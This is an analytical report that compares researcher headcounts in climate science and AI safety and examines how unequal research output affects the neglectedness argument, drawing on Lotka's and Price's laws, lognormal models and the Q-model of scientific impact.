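# Counting researchers when their output is very unequal: climate science and AI safety compared

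## How many researchers work on climate change and on AI safety, and what the numbers are used to argue

A research field's headcount is the number of people who work in it. Funders, governments and career advisers use headcounts to judge how much effort a problem receives and whether it needs more people. A raw headcount counts every researcher equally, or often every full-time equivalent (FTE), where two half-time researchers make one FTE. Researchers differ greatly in how much they produce, which a raw headcount doesn't reflect. A quality-adjusted headcount is meant to correct for this by weighting each researcher by their expected output and adding up the weights.

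People who compare world problems often compare climate change research with AI safety. Climate change research covers the physics of the climate, the effects of warming on nature and society, and ways to limit or adapt to it. AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical work, such as alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), and non-technical work on policy, governance and advocacy. Climate research is a much larger field, so they usually conclude that one more person does more good in AI safety. It is hard to establish how much larger, because nobody seems to have counted the two fields in the same way.

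### Counts of AI safety researchers

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the most detailed public count, estimates that about 600 FTEs were working on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical AI safety, or 1,100 in total. McAleese's earlier estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

McAleese listed organisations, some found with the help of an AI search tool, and used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on AI safety. For organisations that also work on other things, McAleese guessed what fraction of the staff to include. The technical list has 70 entries, the largest of which is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, with 50 FTEs. Among the companies that build leading AI models, Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Many of the rest are university groups or small nonprofits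 with fewer than ten people, and a few are single researchers.

McAleese also fitted a curve to the technical figures from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% a year in organisations. The FTE growth rate is less reliable than the 2025 total because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had its current number of staff. Google DeepMind's 30 people are therefore counted from 2010, when the company was new. This inflates the early figures and makes growth look slower than it was. A rise from 300 to 600 in three years would imply growth of about 26% a year, though part of that rise comes from a longer list of organisations.

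Readers of the estimate pointed out errors in both directions. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with 25 FTEs on the non-technical list, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research, a training and research group, appears twice on the technical list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. An academic made the more serious objection that McAleese had measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Many university researchers do safety work without using the label, and Chinese institutes are easy to miss from outside. McAleese agreed that someone splitting their time between alignment methods and ordinary work on language models would not appear in the count at all.

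The large AI companies are another likely gap. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (March 2026) made a rough count of the people who work on safety at leading AI companies and concluded that they might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of that column, gives the figure as about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Around 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI.

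McAleese's two lists together include 105 FTEs at the first three of these companies, so Olson's number is about three and a half times as high. Replacing McAleese's figure with Olson's would raise the field's total from 1,100 to nearly 1,400. But the two figures may not cover the same kind of job. Olson's method is not public, and "safety" staff at an AI company can include people who handle abusive users or moderate content, whom McAleese would leave out.

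No full organisation-by-organisation count for 2026 seems to exist. If technical FTEs had gone on growing at 21%, there would have been about 750 of them by the autumn of 2026. Other recent figures are judgements by people who know the field. Several come from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit:

- In January 2023 Benjamin Hilton estimated that 400 people were working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. The summary in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* adds about 800 people in complementary roles, a number Hilton was highly unsure of.
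- An undated guide, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, puts the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000.
- In February 2026 Zershaaneh Qureshi, in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, called the figure of 1,100 a possible undercount and estimated "a few thousand people" working on the most important risks from advanced AI.
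- Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the organisation, told a reader that he was confident the number working on misaligned AI was in the thousands and not the tens of thousands. He mentioned newer estimates that 80,000 Hours had commissioned, which remained unpublished.

These estimates are compatible, given what each person was counting. The figure of 600 covers technical work at organisations that a diligent outsider could identify in 2025. A count that also included company staff, academics who don't label their work as AI safety, policy people and another year of growth could reasonably reach 2,000 or 3,000.

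### Counts of climate researchers

For climate change, the largest recent figure comes from Carbon Brief, a British website that covers climate science and policy. In June 2026 it released a research database, described in its *Introducing Project Cosmos*, that holds 1.8 million publications by more than 1.6 million named authors. The number of authors could be mistaken for the size of the field.

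That reading fails because of how Carbon Brief built the database. The team started with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that has summarised climate science since 1990. The IPCC's main reports cite about 107,000 different works. The team then added all 1.38 million works that those works cite. It also added 168,000 publications that cite an IPCC report, about 52,000 studies from 22 climate change journals, and the 642,000 works that those studies cite. Many works appear on more than one of these lists, and removing the duplicates left 1,816,639.

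Most of the database consists of works that climate researchers or their sources have cited. A statistics textbook or a survey of soil types can enter this way, along with its authors. Carbon Brief acknowledges that not every paper focuses on climate change. It deliberately included a wide range of work because it wanted to map the knowledge that climate science builds on and to rank the most cited authors.

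The database also has no starting date, and its oldest item is a Latin translation of Theophrastus's book on plants, printed in 1483. People who died or retired long ago count the same as people working today, and someone who co-wrote one paper in 1985 counts the same as someone who has spent thirty years on climate models.

The 1.6 million climate figure and McAleese's 600 count different things, so their ratio of about 2,700 climate researchers for every technical AI safety researcher has no useful meaning. The first figure covers everyone who ever wrote something within a couple of citation steps of climate science, and the second covers full-time work in one year at organisations with a particular purpose. Counting AI safety the first way would mean including everyone who wrote a paper on the subject, a work cited by those papers, or a work cited by those works in turn. That would bring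 in much of machine learning and statistics, and a fair amount of philosophy and economics. The total would probably be many tens of thousands of people, hardly any of whom have worked on AI safety.

A fair comparison needs the number of climate researchers active in one recent year, ideally in FTEs, but nobody appears to have published that number. The available figures count papers instead, and they depend heavily on how one searches. Khojasteh (2024) used a customised search of Web of Science, a database of academic journals, and found that climate publications grew by more than 10% a year between 1990 and 2021. *The overwhelming growth of climate change science* gives an updated figure of more than 14,000 studies a year. It also cites earlier work led by Max Callaghan of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which found over 40,000 publications for 2018 alone. Callaghan,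 who said that no query is perfect, thought the gap arose mainly because one search checked only titles for climate terms, while the other also checked abstracts and keywords.

Other searches support his point. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Scientific articles on climate change* reports 41,421 articles for 2022, close to the broader figure, and 1,538 for 2001. Fu and Waltman (2021), in *A large-scale bibliometric analysis of global climate change research*, searched titles and abstracts for six phrases such as "global warming", excluded reviews and conference papers, and found 122,815 articles for 2001 to 2018. An earlier study that they cite found 222,060 papers for 1980 to 2014, when yearly output was mostly lower. Even with the most popular database in the field, two careful teams can differ by a factor of two or more in how many papers they count as climate research.

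Papers can give a very rough idea of the number of people, by this relation:

people active in a year = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per author

If a climate paper has five authors on average, and each of them appears on two climate papers a year, the 14,000 papers in the narrow search correspond to 35,000 people, and the 41,000 in the broad search to about 100,000. Both assumptions are guesses, and the estimate counts people rather than FTEs, so an agronomist who wrote one paper on drought and four on fertiliser would count in full. Still, it suggests that there are tens of thousands of active climate researchers, or perhaps somewhat more, which is far below 1.6 million.

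People sometimes cite even larger figures from the labour market to show how few staff AI safety has. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimated 690,900 FTEs in green jobs in 2023, and the United Nations gives 16.2 million jobs in renewable energy worldwide for the same year. Most of these workers build, install and maintain equipment, carrying out solutions that researchers and engineers have already found. AI safety does not yet have a comparable workforce, since many of its methods are still under development. The job figures give a sense of how much society spends on the climate, but they don't help compare the two groups of researchers.

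| Figure | Who or what it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| about 600 (McAleese) | FTEs in technical AI safety, at identifiable organisations | 2025 |
| about 373 (Olson) | safety staff at four AI companies, with "safety" undefined | early 2026 |
| a few thousand (80,000 Hours) | people working on the main risks from advanced AI | early 2026 |
| 1.6 million (Carbon Brief) | authors of works linked by citation to climate science | 1483 onwards |
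| 41,421 (Pesquisa FAPESP) | climate papers, not people | 2022 |
| 16.2 million (United Nations) | jobs in renewable energy | 2023 |

### The neglectedness argument

People mainly use these numbers in an argument about where a newcomer should work. 80,000 Hours ranks world problems by how large, solvable and neglected they are, where "neglected" means receiving little effort for the problem's size. In an article for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi applies the test of neglect to AI. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, about as many people as Qureshi thinks work on the main AI risks worldwide. Qureshi concludes from this that each additional person can make a bigger difference in AI.

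Put step by step, the argument has three premises:

1. The number of people working on a problem is a good measure of the effort it receives.
2. Returns to effort diminish. People tend to take up the most promising work first, so each new person achieves less than the one before.
3. The two problems are otherwise comparable, in that the same proportional increase in effort would do about as much good in either.

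If all three hold, the marginal researcher, meaning the next person to join, adds more in the field with fewer people.

A simple formula shows how much more. Let N be the number of researchers in a field and V the total value of their work, and suppose that value grows with the natural logarithm of N:

V(N) = k · ln(N)

Here k is a constant that stands for everything about the problem except the headcount, including how large it is and how readily it yields to research. One more researcher then adds

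V(N + 1) − V(N) = k · ln(N + 1) − k · ln(N) = k · ln(1 + 1/N)

When x is small, ln(1 + x) is almost equal to x, so the value of one more researcher is close to k/N in any field with more than a few dozen people. The derivative of k · ln(N), which is exactly k/N, gives the same result. In a field with ten times as many people, one more researcher therefore adds about a tenth as much value.

With a logarithm, doubling a field adds the same amount, k · ln(2) or about 0.69k, whatever its starting size. Going from 600 people to 1,200 adds as much as going from 60,000 to 120,000, although the first takes 600 recruits and the second takes 60,000. Economists and career advisers often use this form because it is simple and because equal gains from each doubling seem a reasonable default. But it is an assumption, and other forms of diminishing returns give different answers.

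To make the argument easier to follow, this report uses assumed round figures of 600 researchers for AI safety and 60,000 for climate science. The 600 is close to McAleese's technical count. The 60,000 is not a measurement, but it falls within the range suggested by counts of papers. Later calculations use the same figures, and the ratio between them matters more there than either number.

If k is the same in both fields, one more AI safety researcher adds about k/600 and one more climate researcher adds about k/60,000, a ratio of 100 (99.9 without the approximation). Under these assumptions, a person would need to be about 100 times better suited to climate science for it to be the better choice.

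Any error in either headcount changes the factor of 100 proportionally. If climate science has 100,000 active researchers and AI safety has 600, the ratio is 167. If climate science has 35,000 and AI safety has 3,000, it is about 12. Counting climate research broadly and AI safety narrowly produces the larger ratio, and popular comparisons tend to count this way. Even a ratio of 12 leaves the smaller field with a considerable advantage, so better counting alone would probably not reverse the conclusion.

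Disagreement about the third premise could matter more. When k differs between the fields, the ratio becomes

(k for AI safety ÷ k for climate) × (60,000 ÷ 600)

and the two fields are equally good for a newcomer when k is 100 times as large for climate. 80,000 Hours thinks the difference goes the other way. Its guide to ranking problems argues that climate change will be hugely destructive but is unlikely to end civilisation, whereas advanced AI might. On that view, treating the problems as equal understates the case for AI safety.

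Others put the danger from AI much lower. Qureshi cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI specialists gave on average a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and experienced forecasters from outside the field gave 0.38%. The first figure is about eight times the second, well short of a factor of 100. A sceptic who also doubts that anyone can do useful safety work in advance would lower k for AI safety further. Someone who favours climate work could raise k for climate work, arguing that a good result in a large, established field quickly reaches governments and companies with the means to act on it. A headcount includes none of these judgements, and reasonable people who multiply them together could differ by more than a factor of 100.

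The first premise has received the least attention. Effort includes money and equipment as well as people. 80,000 Hours itself measures AI alignment work in people but climate work in money, citing $6–10 billion a year from philanthropy and about $1.6 trillion in total climate finance. Much of the $1.6 trillion presumably pays for building things, so, like the green jobs figures, it is a poor measure of research.

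Even if we count only people, the premise requires that a researcher in one field do about as much work as a researcher in the other. McAleese's 600 FTEs include both heads of well-known laboratories and first-year researchers, each counted as one FTE if they work full-time. The same is true of the imagined 60,000. If a small share of researchers in either field does most of the work that matters, k/N describes what recruits would add on average, but few of them would add close to that amount.

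## How unequal research output is

How much recruits differ from their field's average depends on how output is distributed among researchers. Research output has a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that a few researchers produce much of the total. For many human traits, by contrast, the average is a good guide. Adult heights follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. Most people are close to the mean, and the exceptions are too few and not different enough to affect the total much. The tallest 1% of adults account for only slightly more than 1% of adults' combined height.

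Mathematicians use a stricter definition, in which a tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. This is hard to check with real data because very large values are rare. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, an informal review of research on performance, recommends looking instead at the top share, the fraction of all output that comes from the most productive 10% or 1%. In many ordinary jobs, the top 10% of workers produce about a quarter of the output and the top 1% produce 3–4%. For income, media sales and scientific citations, the top 10% account for between a third and nearly all of the total.

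A heavy tail is different from a high variance. Suppose that fields A and B have 100 researchers each. In field A, 50 people write nothing and 50 write ten papers each. In field B, 99 people write one paper each and one person writes 34. Field A has the higher variance, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 5 papers, compared with 3.3 in field B. But field B has the heavier tail, and would lose 26% of its papers without its most productive person, while field A would lose 2%.

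### Lotka's law and Price's law

Alfred Lotka made the best-known early measurement in 1926. Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors in *Chemical Abstracts*, an index of the chemical literature, for 1907 to 1916, and credited each paper only to its senior author. The pattern, now called Lotka's law, is

N(x) = C / x^n

where N(x) is the number of authors with x papers, C is the number with one paper, and n is a constant close to 2. If n is exactly 2, then for every 100 authors with one paper there are 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. About 60% of all authors then have a single paper, as Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, points out.

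The law works better for the many authors with few papers than for the few with many. Lotka left out the most prolific chemists when estimating n, and arrived at 1.888. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, went back to the complete data, in which the top author has 346 papers. Lotka's formula with n = 1.97 fitted significantly worse than a curve with an extra factor that shrinks exponentially:

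N(x) ∝ e^(−0.0173x) / x^1.815

The extra factor is 0.98 for one paper and 0.18 for 100 papers, so it removes about four-fifths of the authors who would otherwise have 100. Smolinsky warns that in a sample of nearly 7,000 people even a small misfit can look statistically impressive. Still, output must have a ceiling. When n is 2, authors with x papers each write x · C/x² = C/x papers in total, and the sum C · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) grows without limit. The field's total output and its top authors' share therefore depend on where the tail stops.

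The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a rule that is easier to remember. In a field with P authors, the √P most productive authors write at least half of the papers. Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), derived this from a model in which each success makes another more likely. In the model's limiting case, the top author has about P papers, the next has P/2, the one after that P/3, and so on. Leaving out small corrections, this gives

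papers by the top r authors ≈ P · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r) ≈ P · ln(r)

papers by all P authors ≈ P · ln(P)

share of the top r authors ≈ ln(r) / ln(P)

The share is one half when ln(r) is half of ln(P), which happens when r = √P.

The limiting case doesn't fit real authors, because it implies that the most prolific of a million authors would have about a million papers. Price gives the actual record as 3,904, by the entomologist T. D. A. Cockerell, and thought that real data called for a steeper curve, with a tail that falls off roughly as 1/x^2.7 or 1/x^3 instead of 1/x². The 1/x^2.7 curve gives a record of about 3,400. But on these steeper curves the √P most productive authors write much less than half of the papers, and their share shrinks as the field grows. With the round figures used above, the top 24 or so of the 600 AI safety researchers would write 27–33% of their field's papers, and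 the top 245 or so of the 60,000 climate researchers would write 9–13% of theirs.

Direct tests also contradicted Price's law. In *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"* (1985), Glänzel and Schubert derived the distribution of papers that would satisfy the law exactly and found no evidence that real authors follow it. In Lotka's chemistry data, they found that the √P most productive authors, about 83 people, had written less than 20% of the papers. Paul Nicholls (1988) examined 50 data sets and found that this group had written well under half of the papers. In some of the data sets, authors with only one paper had written more than half of the total. Nicholls also mentioned other studies in which the most productive authors, about 15% of the total, had written half the papers.

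Lotka's law did better, with n around 2.5 in the sciences and humanities and around 3 in the social sciences, but it isn't firmly established either. Nicholls (1989), in *Bibliometric modeling processes and the empirical validity of Lotka's Law*, described the existing tests as mostly inconclusive and hard to compare, because researchers had fitted the curve in different ways.

McAleese applied Price's law to AI safety in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), an earlier count than the one described above, then replaced it with Lotka's law after readers objected. McAleese returned to Price's law in an August 2023 comment, writing that if 400 people work on AI safety full-time, then quite possibly just 20 of them (the square root of 400) make half of the contributions.

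Under Lotka's law with n = 2.5, the top 20 of 400 authors (5%) write at most about 36% of the papers, and with n = 3 they write about 21%. McAleese also fitted the law to posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI alignment where about 80 people had posted in the previous six months. This gave n = 2.3, which is more favourable to the claim. With that value, if the most prolific of 400 authors wrote about 60 posts, the top 20 would write about a third of the total. They would write half only if there were no upper limit on the number of posts per author.

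A field where 20 people made half of the contributions would be unusually concentrated, though not impossible. McAleese expected the rule to hold for the quality of research as well as its quantity, but the tests cover only quantity. Valuable contributions may well be more concentrated than papers, although nobody has measured this for AI safety. Because the rule fails for papers, it gives no particular reason to estimate that 20 people make half of the valuable contributions.

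Price's law would also change the comparison with climate science. Taken literally, it implies that 24 people produce half of the output in AI safety and 245 produce half in climate science. The core of climate science would then be only ten times as large as that of AI safety, although the whole field is 100 times as large. Since the law fails, such an adjustment has no empirical basis.

Old counts of papers can also mislead us about today's headcounts. Price reported from his work with Gürsey that authors differ less in how fast they publish than in how long they keep publishing. Perhaps two-thirds of authors are "transients" who publish a first paper or so and then leave. They make a field look very unequal in a count of everyone who ever published, but few of them would appear in a count of people working in the field full-time this year.

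### Polish scientists and Brazilian fellowship holders

Kwiek and Roszka (2024) used Scopus, a large database of academic publications, to study 152,043 Polish scientists and their 587,558 articles from 1992 to 2021. They covered 15 disciplines in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine, and divided the 30 years into five six-year periods. For each period, they ranked everyone who had published at least one article against others in the same discipline.

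They gave every coauthor full credit for an article and weighted each article by its journal's rank. An article in a journal that ranked above 90% of others counted as 0.9, and one in a journal near the bottom as 0.1. The patterns were very similar when they removed the journal weights or split the credit among coauthors.

Kwiek and Roszka found that the top 10% of Polish scientists produced between 43.8% and 46.6% of the output, depending on the period, and the top 1% produced between 10.1% and 11.6%. These shares hardly changed over three decades, even though the number of active scientists rose from about 23,000 to 93,000. Poland doesn't seem unusual, since an earlier survey by Kwiek found that the top 10% produced about half of the publications across 11 European countries.

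Inequality in output varied more between disciplines than between periods. In 2016–2021 the top 10% produced 58.1% of the output in pharmacology and 39.3% in mathematics. The disciplines closest to AI safety and climate science were much more alike. The top 10% produced 45.0% in computer science, 43.5% in environmental science and 41.3% in Earth and planetary science, and the top 1% produced 12.0%, 10.1% and 9.2% respectively. There is no sign here of a large difference in inequality between AI safety and climate science, but this is weak evidence because technical AI safety is a small and unusual part of computer science.

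The shares depend partly on whom Kwiek and Roszka counted. They left out anyone with no article in a period, which makes output look more equal than it was. They included doctoral students who had published, which has the opposite effect. In the last period, 58% of the scientists had less than ten years of publishing experience, so part of the measured inequality is between beginners and established scientists.

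The journal weights may also be too mild. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, found that the most productive 10% of researchers stood out almost entirely through articles in the top tenth of journals. If an article in a top journal is worth several times as much as an ordinary one, output is more unequal than these shares suggest.

A study from Brazil shows how much it matters which researchers are counted. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, collected the publication records of 26,876 researchers who held a competitive national fellowship between 2001 and 2023. They mainly wanted to know whether productive researchers attract more coauthors or coauthors make researchers more productive, but to find out they had to examine the distribution of papers closely.

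Career totals in this group fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. The logarithm had a mean of 4.22 and a standard deviation, σ, of 0.75. Frota and colleagues checked the fit by generating 10,000 artificial data sets from the fitted curve. Of these, 46% lay further from their curve than the real data did, so there was no reason to reject the lognormal. A power law, the general name for curves like Lotka's, fitted much worse.

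These values imply a median of about e^4.22 = 68 articles per fellow and a mean of about 90. The top 10% would have written about 30% of the articles and the top 1% about 6%. Output is far more equal here than in the Polish results, and not much less equal than in the ordinary jobs in the 80,000 Hours review.

The likely reason is selection. The fellowship rewards sustained, high-quality research, and the study also required at least ten articles and at least ten years between the first and the last. This excluded people who wrote one paper and left, who make up most of Lotka's chemists. Frota and colleagues also think the selection compressed the range of output. Mixing disciplines widened the range, since the median was 126 articles in health sciences and 36 in linguistics, literature and the arts. The spread within a single discipline may therefore be even smaller than σ = 0.75.

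McAleese's list of AI safety researchers falls between the two samples. Like the Brazilian sample, it leaves out people who wrote one paper and moved on, but it includes first-year researchers who would not have qualified for a Brazilian fellowship.

### Why output might be lognormal, and what follows if it is

A lognormal distribution arises when many factors multiply. Suppose a researcher's output depends on choosing a good problem, the technical skill to solve it, working long hours, finishing what they start and writing it up clearly. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all five produces 50% more if these abilities add, but 1.5^5 = 7.6 times as much if they multiply. Multiplying is more plausible wherever failing at one step wastes the others. For example, a brilliant solution to a pointless problem is worth little, as is a good result that nobody writes up.

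The bell curve comes in through logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

output = a₁ · a₂ · … · aₖ

ln(output) = ln(a₁) + ln(a₂) + … + ln(aₖ)

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities of similar size is approximately normal. The logarithm of output is then approximately normal, so output itself is approximately lognormal. If each of the k factors has a standard deviation of s on the logarithmic scale, then σ = s · √k. With eight factors, a σ of 1.3 requires an s of only 0.46. Someone one standard deviation above the median on a single factor would be about 1.6 times as good at it as the median person, which is a modest difference. σ would be larger if the abilities tended to occur together.

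80,000 Hours gives a related model called O-ring production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, a project succeeds only if every step does. If a project has ten steps and a researcher completes each with probability 0.8, the chance of success is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With a probability of 0.9 per step, the chance is about 35%, so a researcher who is modestly better at each step succeeds about three times as often.

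A run of lucky breaks, or advantages that build on earlier ones, can also multiply a person's output and produce a lognormal curve, so a good fit doesn't prove that abilities multiply together.

Once σ is known, the top share follows from a short formula. Let z be the cutoff for the top group on a standard bell curve, which is 1.28 for the top 10% and 2.33 for the top 1%. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution, so that Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then

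top share = Φ(σ − z)

To see why, write y for the logarithm of a researcher's output and μ for its mean. The bell curve for y is proportional to exp(−(y − μ)² / 2σ²). To count output instead of people, weight each person by their output, e^y. Completing the square gives

e^y · exp(−(y − μ)² / 2σ²) ∝ exp(−(y − μ − σ²)² / 2σ²)

This is the same bell curve moved to the right by σ², or σ standard deviations. A cutoff z standard deviations above the mean of the curve for people is therefore z − σ standard deviations above the mean of the curve for output. The fraction of output beyond the cutoff is 1 − Φ(z − σ), or Φ(σ − z).

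The median researcher, with half the field above and half below, produces e^μ. The mean is higher, at e^(μ + σ²/2), because the largest producers raise it. Dividing one by the other gives

median ÷ mean = exp(−σ² / 2)

Take σ = 1.3 as an example:

- The top 10% produce Φ(1.3 − 1.28), or about 51% of the output.
- The top 1% produce Φ(1.3 − 2.33), or about 15%.
- The median researcher produces exp(−0.845), or about 43% of the mean.

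The less productive half of researchers produces about 10% of the output, and roughly three-quarters produce less than the mean. Estimating the value of one more researcher from a headcount gives k/N, which would then be more than twice the median researcher's contribution.

The table gives the same quantities for other values of σ. The last column names the evidence that each value roughly corresponds to.

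| σ | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 1% | Median ÷ mean | Roughly corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 25% | 15% | 4% | 84% | ordinary jobs (80,000 Hours) |
| 0.75 | 30% | 19% | 6% | 75% | Brazilian fellows (Frota and colleagues) |
| 1.10 | 43% | 29% | 11% | 55% | Polish scientists (Kwiek and Roszka) |
| 1.30 | 51% | 37% | 15% | 43% | the worked example |
| 1.64 | 64% | 50% | 25% | 26% | 20 of 400 people making half the contributions |

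Older national studies that Kwiek and Roszka cite give results near the Brazilian end of the range. In Norway, 20% of scientists produced about half of the output, which implies a σ of 0.84. In Italy, 12% produced 35%, which implies a σ of 0.79. For the claim about 20 of 400 AI safety researchers to be true, σ would have to be about twice as large.

The worked example is more unequal than the Polish data, though it is close to the popular summary that the top 10% produce half. In 2016–2021 the top 10% produced 45.5% and the top 1% produced 10.8%, compared with 51% and 15% in the example. No single σ matches both Polish figures, because the top 1% produced slightly less than a lognormal curve fitted to the top 10% implies. A σ of 1.17 matches the top 10% share but puts the top 1% at 12.4%, while a σ of 1.09 matches the top 1% share but puts the top 10% at 42%.

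A power law fits much worse at the top. Under a power law, the top 10% are as unequal among themselves as the whole population, so if they produce 45.5% of all output, the top tenth of them produce 45.5% of that. This would give the top 1% about 21% of the total, nearly twice the real figure. Kwiek and Roszka mention earlier findings that the most productive 10% are as unequal among themselves as scientists in general, but their own data don't support this, since the top tenth of that group produced only about 24% of the group's output.

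The lognormal fails at the bottom of the distribution because a smooth curve cannot represent a large group of people with exactly one paper, let alone people with none. Most of Lotka's chemists had one paper, while the curve that Smolinsky fitted implies a mean of about 3.3. The median chemist therefore wrote about 30% of the mean, a lower share than in the worked example, even though Lotka's data include many more people who were only briefly in the field. For a group of working researchers, values of σ from about 0.75 to 1.3 cover most of this evidence. These values describe past output, which depends partly on luck and cumulative advantage as well as on differences that an employer or funder could have seen beforehand.

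## How much of the inequality can be foreseen

Someone choosing the next researcher to hire or fund cannot know what that person will produce, so the choice depends on predictable output, or what could be expected of a researcher beforehand. This can differ greatly from past output, which is what researchers turned out to produce. In a lottery with a million tickets and a single prize, one ticket holder gets all the money, so the results are as unequal as possible, but before the draw every ticket has the same expected value. If research worked like this, every newcomer would count the same, and a raw headcount would be the right measure.

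Daniel and Todd (2021), in *How much does performance differ between people?*, a long literature review that Todd later summarised for 80,000 Hours, show how far the two distributions can come apart. Suppose that output Y is the product of a factor X, which we can measure beforehand, and an independent factor L, which we can't:

Y = X · L

E[Y | X] = X · E[L]

E[Y | X] is the output we should expect from someone once we know their X. Since E[L] is the same for everyone, our predictions are as unequal as X, however unequal L makes the results. If X is intelligence, which follows a bell curve, and L is heavy-tailed luck, then output is heavy-tailed and correlates with intelligence, but predictions based on intelligence follow a bell curve. A test that correlates with success in research therefore may not identify the few people who will produce much of the total.

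### Cumulative advantage and winner-takes-most citation

Unlike in a lottery, early results in research affect later ones. Early recognition brings resources and attention, which produce more recognition. This process is called cumulative advantage, and the sociologist Robert Merton named it the Matthew effect in 1968. For example, two equally able students might finish similar projects, but only one student's project happens to attract notice. That student gets a better job, with more funding and stronger colleagues, and after twenty years the two have very different records.

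Under cumulative advantage, success becomes easier to predict as careers progress. At the start nobody can tell which student will pull ahead, so a hiring committee comparing beginners would do little better than choosing at random. Ten years later it is fairly easy to predict who will be ahead, because the advantage tends to last. A publication record may then predict an established researcher's future success quite well, even if it is a poor measure of ability.

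Citations can also exaggerate real differences in quality. A reader of Daniel and Todd's online summary objected that citations are a winner-takes-most market, in which people cite the same paper even if it is barely better than the next best. The reader compared this with an example from the economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 work on superstars, in which almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook. Another reader asked what this means for a funder. If the best researcher in an area gets 1,000 more citations than a rival, the rival's work may be only slightly worse, and the best researcher can build on it anyway. Daniel and Todd agreed that talent alone needn't explain large differences in outcomes.

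The objection matters even when citations can be predicted, because a funder could correctly foresee who will get the most and still greatly overestimate how much more that person will contribute than others.

### The Q-model

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) made the most influential attempt to separate luck from lasting personal differences, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They started with 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, and kept the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and no long gaps. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication.

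Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers, which they call the random-impact rule. Many scientists publish their best-known work early or in mid-career, but only because they publish most of their papers then. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers, the resulting careers looked just like the real ones.

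Luck and the number of papers a scientist writes do not fully explain success. One model drew the impact of every paper by every scientist from the same distribution, so that scientists differed only in how many papers they wrote. It reproduced the rule's random timing but not the differences between scientists. In the real data, scientists whose ordinary papers attracted many citations also tended to have the most-cited best papers.

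Sinatra and colleagues therefore added a personal factor, Q:

impact of a paper = Q · p

ln(impact) = ln(Q) + ln(p)

Each scientist has one value of Q for their whole career, while the luck term p varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone. Both are lognormal. Fitting the model to the physicists gave a variance of 0.21 for ln(Q) and 0.93 for ln(p), with no correlation between them. The personal factor so accounts for 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.93), or about 18%, of the variance in a single paper's log impact, and luck accounts for the other 82%.

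Luck averages out over many papers. Taking the mean of ln(impact) over n papers divides the luck variance by n, so the personal share becomes

0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.93/n)

This is 53% for five papers and 82% for twenty. One famous paper barely changes the estimate of Q, because its value is reduced by taking the logarithm and then averaged with those of the other papers.

Among 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, Q estimated from the first half of a career differed from Q estimated from the second half by no more than chance would allow in 95% of cases. Q also ranked Nobel laureates above other physicists more accurately than total citations did, and the number of papers did worst. Writing more doesn't make up for a low Q. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 needs about 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations, while a scientist with a Q of 10 can expect the best of 100 papers to get 250 citations.

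Forecasts of individual careers were less accurate. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from a scientist's first 20 papers and used it to predict their h-index, the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. By the 40th paper, 71% of scientists were within two standard deviations of the forecast, compared with the roughly 95% expected if the model had captured all the uncertainty. Daniel and Todd add that the forecasts succeeded partly because old papers keep collecting citations, which is easier to predict than the reception of new work. The method is also slow, since estimating Q from someone's first six years of work means waiting another ten years for the citations.

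Daniel and Todd used the fitted curves to calculate how unequal each part of the model is:

| Quantity | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in a single paper (p) | 38% | 8.7% |
| Citations over a whole career | 34% | 7.2% |
| Number of papers in a career | 24% | 4.0% |
| Personal factor (Q) | 21% | 3.1% |

The lasting personal factor, Q, is the least unequal of the four. It still matters a good deal over a career, because it multiplies the citations of every paper and scientists with a high Q write somewhat more papers. The fitted values imply that if we ranked physicists by Q, without knowing how many papers they would write, the top 10% would receive about 27% of all career citations. The 10% who turn out to be the most cited would receive 34%. Q would predict roughly 55% of the variance in the logarithm of career citations.

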